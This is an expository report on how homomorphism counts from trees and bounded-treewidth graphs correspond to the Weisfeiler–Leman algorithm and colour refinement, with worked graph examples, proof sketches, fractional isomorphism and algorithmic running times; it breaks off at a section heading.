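# Homomorphism counts and the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm

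## What are the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm and homomorphism counts?

The Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm is a fast test of whether two graphs have the same structure. It gives every vertex a colour, repeatedly refines the colours according to those of the neighbouring vertices, and compares the two graphs' colourings. Homomorphism counts describe a graph by the number of ways to map each small graph F into it so that edges land on edges. Zdeněk Dvořák (2010) and, independently, Dell, Grohe and Rattan (2018), in *Lovász Meets Weisfeiler and Leman*, proved that the basic algorithm fails to distinguish two graphs exactly when every tree has the same number of such maps into both. Stronger versions of the algorithm correspond in the same way to larger families of graphs F.

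The equivalence matters in practice for machine learning on graphs such as molecules and social networks. *Weisfeiler and Leman go Machine Learning* (Morris, Lipman and colleagues, 2021) surveys results showing that the standard graph neural network cannot distinguish two graphs if the basic algorithm cannot. What such a network can count therefore depends on which small graphs belong to a certain family.

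In this report, a graph is a finite set of vertices together with a set of edges, each an unordered pair of distinct vertices. Two vertices that form an edge are adjacent, or neighbours, and the degree of a vertex is its number of neighbours. An isomorphism between two graphs is a one-to-one matching of their vertices in which two vertices of one graph are adjacent exactly when their matches in the other are. Isomorphic graphs differ only in the names of their vertices. No known algorithm decides in polynomial time whether two arbitrary graphs are isomorphic, so quick tests that settle most cases are useful.

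### Colour refinement

The one-dimensional version of the algorithm, 1-WL, goes by the name of colour refinement. All vertices start with the same colour. In each round, two vertices keep a common colour only if they already had one and if, for every colour, they have the same number of neighbours of that colour. As a formula, the colour of v after round i + 1 is

cᵢ₊₁(v) = ( cᵢ(v), {{ cᵢ(u) : u a neighbour of v }} ),

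where the double braces mark a multiset, a collection in which repeats matter and order does not. The procedure stops when a round splits no colour class.

Take a triangle with a tail: vertices a, b and c form the triangle, d hangs off c, and e hangs off d.

| Vertex | Neighbours | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | b, c | white | red | red |
| b | a, c | white | red | red |
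| c | a, b, d | white | blue | blue |
| d | c, e | white | red | yellow |
| e | d | white | green | green |

The first round groups the vertices by degree, so a, b and d, which have two neighbours each, share a colour. The second round separates d from a and b, because d has one blue and one green neighbour, while a and b each have one red and one blue neighbour. A third round changes nothing, because swapping a and b is a symmetry of the graph and no sound procedure could separate them.

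To compare two graphs, one runs the procedure on both and checks whether each colour occurs equally often. A mismatch in any round proves that the graphs are not isomorphic, but if none appears, the test is inconclusive. Grohe (2021) notes in *The Logic of Graph Neural Networks* that the colouring of a graph with n vertices and m edges stabilises after fewer than n rounds, and that a good implementation takes time of order (n + m) log n. According to Aivasiliotis, Roth and colleagues (2026), in *Homomorphism Indistinguishability Beyond Graphs*, the probability that the test separates two non-isomorphic random graphs tends to 1 as the graphs grow.

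In 1965 the chemist H. L. Morgan published a procedure for indexing molecules that is related to the Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm. It numbers each vertex by its degree, then repeatedly replaces each vertex's number with the sum of its neighbours' numbers. The sum keeps less information than the multiset of those numbers. Boris Weisfeiler and Andrei Leman described a two-dimensional algorithm in 1968, and Grohe credits the general version to László Babai and Rudolf Mathon.

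### Counting homomorphisms

A homomorphism from a graph F to a graph G is a map from the vertices of F to the vertices of G that sends every edge to an edge. It need not be one-to-one, since two vertices of F can map to the same vertex of G if they are not adjacent. It can also map non-adjacent vertices to adjacent ones. We write hom(F, G) for the number of homomorphisms from F to G, and we call F the pattern and G the host graph.

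A single vertex can map to any vertex of the host, so its count is n, the number of vertices in the host. A single edge can map to any edge of the host in either direction, so its count is 2m, where m is the number of edges. When the host is the triangle with a tail, these counts are 5 and 10.

A homomorphism from a path with ℓ edges is a walk of ℓ steps in the host, a sequence of vertices in which each is adjacent to the next. A walk may turn back and revisit vertices. The number of such walks is the sum of all entries of Aˡ, where A is the adjacency matrix, with a 1 for each adjacent pair and a 0 elsewhere. A two-step walk consists of a middle vertex and two independently chosen neighbours of it, so the number of two-step walks is the sum of the squared degrees. For the triangle with a tail, this is 4 + 4 + 9 + 4 + 1 = 22.

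The number of homomorphisms from the star with k leaves to a graph G is the sum of the k-th powers of the degrees of G's vertices. For example, if G has vertices of degrees 2, 3, 3 and 2, the star with three leaves has 8 + 27 + 27 + 8 = 70 homomorphisms into G (Grohe, *The Algebra of Homomorphism Counts*, lecture slides).

When the pattern is a triangle, its three vertices are all adjacent to one another, so a homomorphism must map them to three different vertices that form a triangle in the host graph. The pattern can be mapped onto each of these triangles in six ways, so the homomorphism count is six times the number of triangles in the host.

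For most patterns, homomorphism counts are less directly related to the number of copies. The triangle with a tail contains 6 copies of the path on three vertices, and each copy gives two homomorphisms, one per direction, for a total of 12. The other 10 of the 22 homomorphisms go along an edge and straight back, so they send both ends of the path to the same vertex. A homomorphism count therefore includes copies of the pattern's folded versions as well as copies of the pattern itself. For any pattern, a fixed formula converts between homomorphism counts and copy counts.

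Counting folded maps, which send two or more pattern vertices to the same host vertex, makes the numbers much easier to compute. Suppose the pattern is a tree and one of its vertices already has an image. The branches below that vertex can then be mapped into the host independently, because their images may overlap, so the number of ways to map them all is the product of the numbers for each branch. Counting true copies would require checking that no two branches use the same host vertex.

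### Lovász's theorem

László Lovász proved in 1967, with a short argument, that the full list of homomorphism counts determines a graph up to isomorphism: if hom(F, G) = hom(F, H) for every graph F, then G and H are isomorphic.

Any homomorphism from F to G has an image, the subgraph of G made up of the vertices and edges that it hits. So one can specify a homomorphism in two steps, first choosing the subgraph and then choosing a map from F onto it. Let surj(F, F′) be the number of homomorphisms from F to F′ that hit every vertex and every edge, and let sub(F′, G) be the number of subgraphs of G isomorphic to F′. Then

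hom(F, G) = Σ surj(F, F′) · sub(F′, G),

where the sum runs over all graphs F′, one for each isomorphism type. For the path on three vertices and the triangle with a tail, only two types contribute, the path itself and the single edge, and the sum is 2 · 6 + 2 · 5 = 22.

We can write hom, surj and sub as infinite tables whose rows and columns list all graphs in order of size. A graph cannot map onto a larger one, so surj(F, F′) is zero whenever F′ is larger than F, and the table for surj has only zeros on one side of its diagonal. The diagonal entry for F is the number of symmetries of F, which is at least 1. Such a triangular table is invertible, so we can compute sub from hom one pattern at a time, starting with the smallest. At each pattern F, every term of the sum except the one for F itself is already known, so the equation gives sub(F, G).

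If G and H have equal homomorphism counts, this procedure gives them equal subgraph counts. Since G contains itself, H must contain a copy of G. By the same argument G contains a copy of H, and two finite graphs that contain each other are isomorphic. Grohe's slides arrange the argument slightly differently. There the table for injective homomorphisms is triangular in the opposite direction, and the whole table for hom is a product of invertible factors, so no two of its columns are equal. Neither version needs a pattern larger than the graphs being compared.

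The theorem does not yield a practical isomorphism test, because there are very many patterns and single entries can be hard to compute. When the host is a triangle, for example, hom(F, G) is the number of ways to colour the vertices of F with three colours so that neighbours differ, and even deciding whether one such colouring exists is NP-complete. Dell and colleagues give this as a reason to restrict the list to a class of patterns for which counting is easy. Two graphs are homomorphism indistinguishable over a class of patterns if they have equal counts from every pattern in the class. This relation is isomorphism when the class contains all graphs, and it can be weaker for smaller classes.

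### A six-cycle and two triangles

The standard example of such a weaker relation is a pair of graphs, a cycle of length six and a graph made of two separate triangles. Both have six vertices and six edges, but they are not isomorphic because only the cycle is connected.

Colour refinement does not separate the two graphs. All twelve vertices start white, and each has exactly two white neighbours, so no round gives any two vertices different colours. Kunisky and Sawczuk (2026) point out in *Transfer of Weisfeiler-Leman equivalence under graph operations* that the same happens with any two graphs that have the same number of vertices and in which every vertex has the same degree d.

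Tree counts also agree, as the theorem requires. For a tree T with t vertices, a homomorphism can send a chosen starting vertex to any of the six vertices of the host graph. Moving outwards from there, it must send each further vertex to one of the two neighbours of its parent's image. Both graphs therefore have 6 · 2ᵗ⁻¹ homomorphisms from T, whatever its shape.

Cycle patterns behave differently. A homomorphism from a cycle of length ℓ is a closed walk of ℓ steps. In both host graphs, a walk is determined by its starting vertex and a sequence of left or right steps. The walk is closed in the six-cycle when the difference between the numbers of right and left steps is a multiple of 6, and in a triangle when that difference is a multiple of 3.

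| Pattern | Six-cycle | Two triangles |
|---|---|---|
| Single vertex | 6 | 6 |
| Edge | 12 | 12 |
| Any tree with 4 vertices | 48 | 48 |
| Triangle | 0 | 12 |
| Four-cycle | 36 | 36 |
| Five-cycle | 0 | 60 |

The triangle separates the pair because it has 0 homomorphisms into one graph and 12 into the other. The four-cycle is not a tree either, but it has the same number of homomorphisms into both graphs. A pattern that is not a tree can separate some pair of graphs that colour refinement does not distinguish, but it need not separate this pair.

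### Colouring tuples of vertices

To make the test stronger, one can colour groups of vertices. The k-dimensional Weisfeiler–Leman algorithm, k-WL for short, assigns a colour to every ordered k-tuple of vertices. The starting colour of a tuple is its atomic type, a record of which entries are equal and which are adjacent. In each round the algorithm runs through all vertices w of the graph. For each w it forms k new tuples by putting w in place of the first entry, of the second, and so on, and it keeps the k colours of these tuples together as one bundle. The new colour of the original tuple consists of its old colour and the multiset of all n bundles. For pairs the rule reads

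Cᵢ₊₁(u, v) = ( Cᵢ(u, v), {{ ( Cᵢ(u, w), Cᵢ(w, v) ) : w any vertex }} ).

When k = 1, a bundle would contain only the colour of w and would not record whether w is adjacent to v. Dell and colleagues therefore add the atomic type of the pair (v, w) to the bundle, and 1-WL then divides the vertices of a graph into the same classes as colour refinement. For larger k the addition changes nothing, because the other colours already contain that information. Two graphs are WL-equivalent in dimension k if k-WL produces each colour equally often in both. For each fixed k, k-WL runs in time polynomial in n, with an exponent that grows in proportion to k.

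One round of 2-WL distinguishes the six-cycle from the two triangles. The initial colourings agree, since each graph has 36 ordered pairs, of which 6 repeat a vertex, 12 are adjacent and 18 are neither. For each adjacent pair (u, v) in the two triangles, one vertex w is adjacent to both u and v, so one bundle is "adjacent, adjacent". No such w exists in the six-cycle, so adjacent pairs get different colours in the two graphs, which proves that the graphs are not isomorphic.

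k-WL has two versions, which differ in strength. The rule above is the folklore version. The oblivious version forms a separate multiset of colours for each position of the tuple, so it does not record which colours belong to the same w. *Extending the Design Space of Graph Neural Networks by Rethinking Folklore Weisfeiler-Lehman (2023)* gives both formulas and writes k-FWL for the folklore one. For pairs, the oblivious version counts how many w are adjacent to u and how many are adjacent to v, but does not record whether any w is adjacent to both. These separate counts agree on the six-cycle and the two triangles in every round. Oblivious 2-WL is only as powerful as colour refinement.

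The same shift holds in every higher dimension. *The Power of the Weisfeiler-Leman Algorithm for Machine Learning with Graphs (2021)* states that its k-WL is as powerful as the folklore (k − 1)-WL, and *Weisfeiler and Leman Go Relational (2022)* notes that papers on graph learning usually use "k-WL" for the oblivious version.

Here k-WL always means the folklore version. When a machine-learning paper places a network "below 3-WL", "3-WL" usually refers to the algorithm called 2-WL here. One way to identify a paper's convention is to check how many variables it gives the logic equivalent to k-WL. In the folklore numbering, k-WL has the same power as first-order logic with counting quantifiers and k + 1 variables, as in the list of equivalent tests in *An Almost-tight Size Lower Bound for Bounded Treewidth Homomorphism-Distinguishability* (Lichter and Vinall-Smeeth, 2026). In the oblivious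 numbering, the equivalent logic has k variables for k of at least 2.

### Treewidth

The patterns that match k-WL are the graphs of treewidth at most k. Treewidth measures how far a graph is from being a tree, and it is defined using tree decompositions. A tree decomposition of a graph F consists of a tree and, for each node of the tree, a set of vertices of F called a bag. Every vertex and every edge of F must lie inside some bag, and for each vertex of F, the nodes whose bags contain it must form a connected part of the tree. The width of the decomposition is the size of its largest bag minus one, and the treewidth of F is the smallest width of any of its tree decompositions.

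If F is a tree, we can use one bag for each edge, containing the edge's two endpoints. Each bag has size 2, so the width is 1. The definition subtracts one so that trees have treewidth 1. Forests are the only graphs with treewidth at most 1.

A six-cycle with vertices numbered 1 to 6 in order can be drawn as a hexagon, which the three diagonals from vertex 1 cut into four triangles. The triangles are the bags: {1, 2, 3}, {1, 3, 4}, {1, 4, 5} and {1, 5, 6}, arranged along a path in that order. Each edge of the cycle lies in one of them. Vertex 1 occurs in all four bags, vertices 3, 4 and 5 each occur in two consecutive bags, and vertices 2 and 6 each occur in one, so the second condition also holds. The width is 2. No decomposition has smaller width, since a cycle is not a forest, and the same construction gives treewidth 2 for cycles of every length.

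The complete graph on n vertices, in which all pairs are adjacent, has the largest possible treewidth for a graph of that size, n − 1, because every tree decomposition of it has a bag containing all the vertices. The triangle is both a cycle and a complete graph, and its treewidth is 2 either way.

A tree decomposition also shows how to count homomorphisms piece by piece. Once we fix where a bag's vertices map in the host graph, we can map the parts of the pattern on different sides of the bag independently, like the branches of a tree. If the pattern has treewidth k, we need to handle at most k + 1 of its vertices at a time. When k-WL refines the colour of a k-tuple, it also considers k + 1 vertices at a time, the k in the tuple and one further vertex w.

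## Why do tree counts match colour refinement?

For any two graphs G and H, the following three statements are equivalent.

1. hom(T, G) = hom(T, H) for every tree T.
2. Colour refinement does not distinguish G and H.
3. G and H are fractionally isomorphic, which means that a certain system of linear equations has a nonnegative solution.

The equivalence of the first two statements goes back to Dvořák's *On recognizing graphs by numbers of homomorphisms* (2010). Dell and colleagues credit the equivalence of the last two to Tinhofer, who published it in 1986 and 1991. *Homomorphism counting for immersion-closed classes is not isomorphism* (2026) even defines colour refinement as equality of tree counts.

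Including forests in the first statement would add nothing. A homomorphism from a disconnected pattern is an independent choice of homomorphism from each connected component, so the pattern's count is the product of the components' counts, as Grohe (2020) observes in *Counting Bounded Tree Depth Homomorphisms*. Two graphs with the same counts for all trees therefore have the same counts for all forests.

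### Stars and the first round

The star with j leaves has Σ deg(v)ʲ homomorphisms into a graph, summed over all vertices v. Together, these counts determine how many vertices have each degree. If nₖ is the number of vertices of degree k, then the count for the star with j leaves is Σ nₖ · kʲ, summed over k. In a graph with n vertices, the degrees lie between 0 and n − 1, so the stars with 0, 1, …, n − 1 leaves (the star with no leaves is a single vertex) give n linear equations in the n unknowns nₖ. The coefficients kʲ form a Vandermonde matrix, a table of successive powers of distinct numbers. Every such matrix is invertible, so the equations have only one solution.

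Two graphs have equal homomorphism counts from all stars exactly when they have the same degree sequence, which colour refinement computes in its first round.

The examples here are three graphs with five vertices and five edges each. The first is the triangle with a tail from the previous section, in which a, b and c form the triangle, d is attached to c, and e is attached to d. The second is a four-cycle p, q, r, s with one more vertex t attached to p. The third is a five-cycle.

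| Tree | Triangle with a tail | Four-cycle with a tail | Five-cycle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single vertex | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Edge | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Star with 2 leaves | 22 | 22 | 20 |
| Star with 3 leaves | 52 | 52 | 40 |
| Path with 3 edges | 48 | 46 | 40 |

The star with two leaves separates the five-cycle from the first two graphs. No star separates those two from each other, because both have degrees 3, 2, 2, 2 and 1. The second round of colour refinement does separate them: the vertex of degree 1 has a neighbour of degree 2 in the first graph and of degree 3 in the second. The path with three edges also separates them.

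### Colours determine counts

To compute tree counts, pick a vertex of the tree as its root and let hom(T, G, v) be the number of homomorphisms from T to G that send the root to v. Suppose the root has children c₁, …, cₘ, and let Tᵢ be the branch that starts at cᵢ. Each child must go to a neighbour of v, and the branches do not constrain one another. Hence

hom(T, G, v) = ∏ᵢ Σᵤ hom(Tᵢ, G, u),

where the product runs over the children and the sum over the neighbours u of v. A tree with a single vertex has the value 1 at every v. Barceló, Geerts and colleagues (2021), in *Graph Neural Networks with Local Graph Parameters*, use this recursion in a more general form, in which extra patterns may hang off the vertices of the tree.

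If we root the path with three edges at an inner vertex, the root has two children, a leaf and a vertex with a single leaf below it. The recursion then gives the number of homomorphisms that send the root to v as deg(v) times the sum of the degrees of v's neighbours.

| Vertices | Degree | Degrees of neighbours | Count with the root at this vertex |
|---|---|---|---|
| a, b | 2 | 3, 2 | 10 each |
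| c | 3 | 2, 2, 2 | 18 |
| d | 2 | 3, 1 | 8 |
| e | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| p | 3 | 2, 2, 1 | 15 |
| q, s | 2 | 3, 2 | 10 each |
| r | 2 | 2, 2 | 8 |
| t | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The first graph's values add up to 48 and the second's to 46, as in the earlier table.

One direction of the theorem follows from the recursion by induction on the number of rounds. The depth of a rooted tree is the largest distance from its root to a leaf. We show that vertices with the same colour after d rounds have equal counts from all rooted trees of depth at most d. This is true for d = 0, where the only tree is a single vertex. For d ≥ 1, suppose two vertices v and w, possibly in different graphs, have the same colour after d rounds. By the definition of a round, we can pair the neighbours of v with those of w so that the members of each pair had the same colour after d − 1 rounds. By induction, the members of each pair have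 equal counts from all rooted trees of depth at most d − 1. Each sum in the recursion therefore has the same value at v as at w, and so does the product. If two graphs have each colour equally often after d rounds, adding up over all vertices gives equal total counts from these trees.

The converse is harder to prove, because a single tree can have equal counts at vertices of different colours. In the table, d and r both have the value 8, although their neighbours have different degrees. They are separated by the tree whose root has a single child with two leaves. Its count at v is the sum of the squares of the degrees of v's neighbours, which is 10 at d and 8 at r. We still have to show that whenever colours differ, some tree has different counts, even after we add up the counts over all vertices and can no longer tell how much each vertex contributed.

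### Tree unfoldings

Dell and colleagues start by representing colours as trees. The tree unfolding of G at v is a rooted tree whose nodes are the walks in G that start at v. The root is the walk with no steps, and the children of a walk extend it by one step. Since walks may turn back, the unfolding is infinite unless v has no neighbours. Cutting it off below depth d leaves a finite tree.

At depth 2, the unfolding at d has two children, one for the step to c and one for the step to e. The child for c has three children and the child for e has one. The unfolding at r also has two children, each with two children. The rooted path does not distinguish these trees because its count is the number of children times the number of grandchildren, which is 2 · 4 in both.

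Two vertices have the same colour after d rounds exactly when their unfoldings, cut at depth d, are isomorphic as rooted trees. The unfolding at v to depth d + 1 is a root joined to the depth-d unfoldings at v's neighbours, which up to isomorphism gives the same information as the multiset of the neighbours' colours after d rounds. Dell and colleagues credit the observation to Angluin. *Universal covers, color refinement, and two-variable counting logic* (Krebs and Verbitsky, 2014) uses a smaller tree, the universal cover, which contains only the walks that never immediately reverse a step. The cut-off universal covers of two vertices are isomorphic exactly when their cut-off unfoldings are, so both kinds of tree give the same test.

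For a rooted tree T′ of depth d, let Cr(T′, G) be the number of vertices of G whose unfolding to depth d is isomorphic to T′. These numbers are the counts of each colour in each round, so colour refinement distinguishes two graphs exactly when Cr(T′, ·) differs between them for some T′.

### From counts back to colours

Each homomorphism from a rooted tree T to G that sends the root to v corresponds to exactly one map from T into the unfolding at v. The map sends a node t to the walk in G formed by the images of the vertices on the path from the root of T to t. This walk starts at v, so it is a node of the unfolding. The map is depth-preserving, meaning that it sends nodes at depth i to nodes at depth i. Replacing each walk by its last vertex recovers the homomorphism.

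Let Hom⃗(T, T′) be the number of depth-preserving homomorphisms between two rooted trees of the same depth, and set it to zero if the depths differ. Sorting the homomorphisms from T to G by the unfolding at the root's image gives

hom(T, G) = Σ Hom⃗(T, T′) · Cr(T′, G),

where the sum runs over all rooted trees T′, one for each isomorphism type. For the rooted path and the triangle with a tail, the sum is 2 · 10 + 18 + 8 + 2 = 48. The factor 2 is there because a and b have the same unfolding.

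The identity expresses the tree counts as a matrix Hom⃗, which does not depend on G, times the list of colour counts. If we can undo the multiplication by Hom⃗, equal tree counts imply equal colour counts. The method is the one that proves Lovász's theorem, now applied to rooted trees. The image of a depth-preserving homomorphism from T to T′ is a subtree of T′ that contains the root and reaches the full depth. Let Surj⃗(T, S) be the number of depth-preserving homomorphisms from T that hit every node of S, and let Sub⃗(S, T′) be the number of subtrees of T′ that are isomorphic to S, with the root matched to the root. Then

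Hom⃗ = Surj⃗ · Sub⃗.

As in Lovász's theorem, Surj⃗ is lower triangular and Sub⃗ is upper triangular when the trees are ordered by size, and both matrices are invertible.

At depth 1 the calculation is small enough to do by hand. The trees of depth 1 are the stars rooted at their centres, and Cr counts the vertices of each degree. A star with j leaves has kʲ depth-preserving homomorphisms into a star with k leaves, so the factorisation says that

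kʲ = Σ surj(j, m) · C(k, m),

where surj(j, m) is the number of ways to map j things onto m things, C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m things out of k, and the sum runs over m.

The triangle with a tail has 10, 22 and 52 homomorphisms from the stars with one, two and three leaves. Let xₘ be the number of ways to choose a vertex and m of its neighbours. Undoing the first factor means solving

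- 10 = x₁
- 22 = x₁ + 2x₂
- 52 = x₁ + 6x₂ + 6x₃

from the top down, which gives x₁ = 10, x₂ = 6 and x₃ = 1. Undoing the second factor means solving

- 10 = n₁ + 2n₂ + 3n₃
- 6 = n₂ + 3n₃
- 1 = n₃

from the bottom up. The result is one vertex of degree 3, three of degree 2 and one of degree 1, which is correct.

The second step needs care because the matrices are infinite. The first step works upwards from the smallest tree, as in Lovász's theorem, and each equation has finitely many terms. In the second step, the equation for a tree involves all the larger trees that contain it, and since there is no largest tree, there is no equation to start from. The example avoided this problem only because no vertex had more than three neighbours.

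The same remedy works in general. In a graph with n vertices, each vertex has at most n − 1 neighbours, so every node of an unfolding has at most n − 1 children. For each depth d, only finitely many trees satisfy this bound. Dell and colleagues discard the rows and columns of all other trees. The remaining part of Sub⃗ is still triangular with no zero on its diagonal, and all its sums are finite.

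The same argument can be made without matrices. Suppose G and H have the same tree counts but different colour counts at some depth d. Only finitely many trees of depth d occur as unfoldings in either graph, so among those with different Cr values there is a largest one, T′. By the first step, Σ Sub⃗(T′, S) · Cr(S, ·) has the same value for G and H. Every tree S that contributes to this sum is either T′ or larger than T′, and the larger ones contribute equally to both sides. The term for T′ must then be equal too, which contradicts the choice of T′.

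Isolated vertices need separate treatment because their unfolding is a single node, so they contribute nothing to the count of any tree with an edge. The count of the single-vertex tree is the total number of vertices, so subtracting the number of non-isolated vertices gives the number of isolated ones.

### A proof by growth rates

Kozachinskiy (2025), in *Dvořák–Dell–Grohe–Rattan theorem via an asymptotic argument*, describes Dvořák's proof as logical and the one by Dell, Grohe and Rattan as linear-algebraic. The paper gives a third proof, about two pages long, that constructs distinguishing trees explicitly.

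The proof begins by ranking the colours of each round. After one round a colour is a degree, and larger degrees rank higher. After a later round a colour is a multiset of colours from the round before. One multiset ranks higher than another if it contains more copies of the highest-ranked colour whose count differs between the two.

The claim is that for each depth there is a sequence of trees whose counts at higher-ranked colours outgrow those at lower-ranked ones. At depth 1, the star with j leaves works because its count at a vertex of degree k is kʲ, and 3ʲ, for example, eventually exceeds any fixed multiple of 2ʲ. For the next depth, we attach a tree from the existing sequence to a new root by an edge, so that the count at v is the sum of the old counts over v's neighbours. If the tree comes late enough in the sequence, the highest-ranked neighbours dominate this sum, which puts the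 counts at different colours in the right order. Gluing N copies of the new tree together at the root raises each count to the N-th power, so the ratio between the larger and smaller of any two different counts grows without bound as N increases.

The theorem follows from such a sequence. If two graphs have different colour counts, there is a highest-ranked colour that occurs unequally often. Colours ranked above it contribute equally to both totals, and the contributions of those below it are negligible for large N, so the totals differ.

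For the triangle with a tail and the four-cycle with a tail, stars with three leaves are late enough. The sum of the cubes of the neighbours' degrees is 35 at a, b, q and s, 28 at d, 27 at t, 24 at c, 17 at p, 16 at r and 8 at e, which puts the colours in the order of their ranks. Let the tree have N branches, each a child of the root with three leaves of its own. The totals are

- 2 · 35ᴺ + 28ᴺ + 24ᴺ + 8ᴺ for the triangle with a tail
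- 2 · 35ᴺ + 27ᴺ + 17ᴺ + 16ᴺ for the four-cycle with a tail

With one branch, the tree is a star with four leaves, and both totals are 130 because stars do not separate these graphs. With two branches, the totals are 3874 and 3724. This tree has nine vertices, while a path with four vertices already separates the pair, so the construction is not designed to produce small trees.

### Rounds and depth

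Tracking depth in the arguments above gives a sharper theorem. Two graphs have the same colour counts after d rounds exactly when they have equal homomorphism counts from every tree of depth at most d. An unrooted tree has depth at most d if some choice of root gives it that depth. For example, the path with three edges has depth 2 when rooted at an inner vertex, and it separates the two graphs with tails, which colour refinement separates in round 2.

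The theorem also has a version for single vertices, which Grohe's survey *word2vec, node2vec, graph2vec, X2vec* (2020) calls the theorem's graph-theoretic core. It states that two vertices receive the same stable colour exactly when, for every rooted tree, as many homomorphisms send the root to one vertex as to the other. Barceló and colleagues prove the versions with d rounds, for vertices and for graphs, by induction on d.

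The hard step of their induction concerns two vertices v and w at which all rooted trees of depth at most d have equal counts. They must show that v and w have equally many neighbours of each colour from round d − 1. Let these numbers be n₁, n₂, … for v and m₁, m₂, … for w. By induction there are finitely many trees S₁, …, S_K of depth at most d − 1 whose counts together tell all the colours apart. Write aᵢⱼ for the count of Sᵢ at a vertex of colour j. Hanging Sᵢ below a new root gives the equation

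Σⱼ aᵢⱼ nⱼ = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ mⱼ.

These K equations may not be enough to conclude that nⱼ = mⱼ, because the table of the aᵢⱼ need not be invertible.

More equations come from gluing. If we join several copies of the trees Sᵢ at their roots and hang the result below a new root, the depth does not increase, and the product of the corresponding aᵢⱼ takes the place of a single aᵢⱼ. One can choose how many copies of each tree to use so that the products, x₁, x₂, … for the different colours, are all distinct. Using the whole bundle once, twice, three times and so on then gives equations with coefficients xⱼ, xⱼ², xⱼ³, and so on. This is a Vandermonde system again, as with the stars, and its only solution is nⱼ = mⱼ for every j. (The xⱼ are positive, because every tree has at least one homomorphism rooted at a vertex that has a neighbour. When vertices carry labels some counts can be zero, and the published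 proof includes an extra argument for this.)

Dell and colleagues note that for graphs with n vertices, it is enough to count homomorphisms from trees of depth at most n − 1. This bound is close to the best possible, because Krebs and Verbitsky construct pairs of n-vertex graphs that colour refinement distinguishes only after (1 − o(1))n rounds, where o(1) is a quantity that shrinks to zero as n grows. Such a pair has equal counts from all trees of depth well below n but different counts from some deeper tree.

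Comparing vertices in two different graphs can take about twice as many rounds as comparing vertices in the same graph. Norris had shown that if two vertices of an n-vertex graph have the same colour after n − 1 rounds, they have the same colour in every later round. In 1995 she asked whether n rounds are enough for vertices in two different graphs. Krebs and Verbitsky proved that they are not, and that the worst case needs (2 − o(1))n rounds. Norris's question came from distributed computing, where identical processors without names exchange messages along the edges of a network. Two processors are in the same state at time t if their unfoldings agree to depth t. Message-passing neural networks work in much the same way, with one layer in place of each round.

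The theorem extends to graphs with labelled vertices, such as molecules whose atoms are labelled by type. Colour refinement then starts with the labels as its colours, the tree patterns are labelled too, and homomorphisms must preserve the labels. Böker's *Color Refinement, Homomorphisms, and Hypergraphs* (2019) states this version and uses it to derive a similar theorem for hypergraphs, in which an edge may join more than two vertices.

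### Fractional isomorphism

The third statement of the theorem comes from writing graph isomorphism as a system of equations. Let A and B be the adjacency matrices of G and H, and let X be a matrix of unknowns with one row for each vertex of G and one column for each vertex of H. The equations are

- AX = XB
- X**1** = **1**
- **1**ᵀX = **1**ᵀ

where **1** is a column of ones of the appropriate length. The second and third equations say that every row and every column of X adds up to 1. If the entries must also be nonnegative integers, then each row and each column contains a single 1 and otherwise zeros. Such an X matches the vertices of G one to one with those of H, and the first equation says that the matching preserves adjacency. The nonnegative integer solutions are therefore exactly the isomorphisms.

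A fractional isomorphism is a solution whose entries are nonnegative but need not be whole numbers. It can match a vertex of G partly to one vertex of H and partly to others. For the six-cycle and the two triangles, the matrix with 1/6 in every entry is a solution. Each row and column adds up to 1, and since every vertex in both graphs has two neighbours, AX and XB both have 2/6 in every entry.

If colour refinement fails to distinguish two graphs with adjacency matrices A and B, we can build a solution X of AX = XB as follows. For a vertex v of the first graph and a vertex w of the second, let the entry of X be 1/s if v and w have the same stable colour, where s is the number of vertices of that colour in each graph, and 0 otherwise. The rows and columns of X then sum to 1. To check the equation, suppose that v has colour C and w has colour D, and that each graph has s vertices of colour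 C and s′ of colour D. If v has d neighbours of colour D and w has c neighbours of colour C, then the entry of AX is d/s′ and the entry of XB is c/s. These are equal because sd and s′c both equal the number of edges between the two colours (with each edge counted twice if C = D).

Conversely, suppose X is a fractional isomorphism. Link a vertex v of G to a vertex w of H whenever their entry in X is positive. These links divide the vertices of both graphs into connected groups. Fix one group and count each vertex's neighbours in that group within its own graph. The equation AX = XB implies that the count at each vertex of either graph is a weighted average of the counts at the vertices linked to it. The largest count within any group can only be an average of equally large counts, so all counts within that group are equal. Vertices in the same group therefore have equally many neighbours in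 every group, and colour refinement never separates them. Each group also contains equally many vertices of G and H, because the rows and columns of X add up to 1, so colour refinement does not distinguish the graphs.

Solving linear equations in nonnegative integers is NP-hard in general, but polynomial-time algorithms find nonnegative rational solutions. One can also look for the nonnegative matrix X with row and column sums 1 that makes AX − XB as small as possible. The *word2vec, node2vec, graph2vec, X2vec* survey reports that if the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a standard method for minimising convex functions, is used for this, its iterations closely correspond to the rounds of colour refinement. If X may also have negative entries, the system has a solution exactly when the two graphs have equal homomorphism counts from every path, which is a weaker condition than equal counts from every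 tree.

### Deciding infinitely many equalities at once

By the theorem, one run of colour refinement decides whether two graphs with n vertices and m edges have equal homomorphism counts from every tree, without computing any of the counts. Finding the stable colourings takes time O((n + m) log n). Dell and colleagues point out that, by contrast, every algorithm they knew for computing a single count hom(T, G), with both T and G as input, takes quadratic time.

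The running time depends on carefully choosing which colour class to process next. A direct implementation that checks every edge in every round takes time proportional to n · m on long paths, because the number of rounds grows with n. Berkholz, Bonsma and Grohe describe a faster implementation in detail in *Tight Lower and Upper Bounds for the Complexity of Canonical Colour Refinement* (2015). They trace its time bound to Cardon and Crochemore and to a simpler algorithm by Paige and Tarjan, both of which build on Hopcroft's method for minimising finite automata.

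The algorithm keeps a stack of colour classes that it still has to use. It takes one class R off the stack, counts each vertex's neighbours in R, and splits every class whose members have different counts. The new parts go onto the stack, except that the algorithm leaves out a largest part if the old class was not on the stack. It can do this because it has already used the old class, and vertices with equally many neighbours in the old class and in all parts but one also have equally many in the last part. So each time the algorithm uses a class containing a given vertex, that class is at most half as large as the last one it used containing that vertex. This can happen at most about log n times per vertex, and each time takes work proportional to the vertex's degree. Summing over all vertices gives the bound.

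Berkholz and colleagues also proved that no algorithm of this general kind can be faster by more than a constant factor. They consider all procedures that compute the stable colouring by repeatedly splitting classes according to numbers of neighbours. For each step, they count only the edges between the classes it splits and the classes it uses to split them. For certain graphs, every possible sequence of steps requires at least a constant times (n + m) log n work by this measure. The model covers every colour refinement algorithm known to them, so a faster one would have to find the stable colouring in some other way.

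## Which patterns match the higher-dimensional algorithm?

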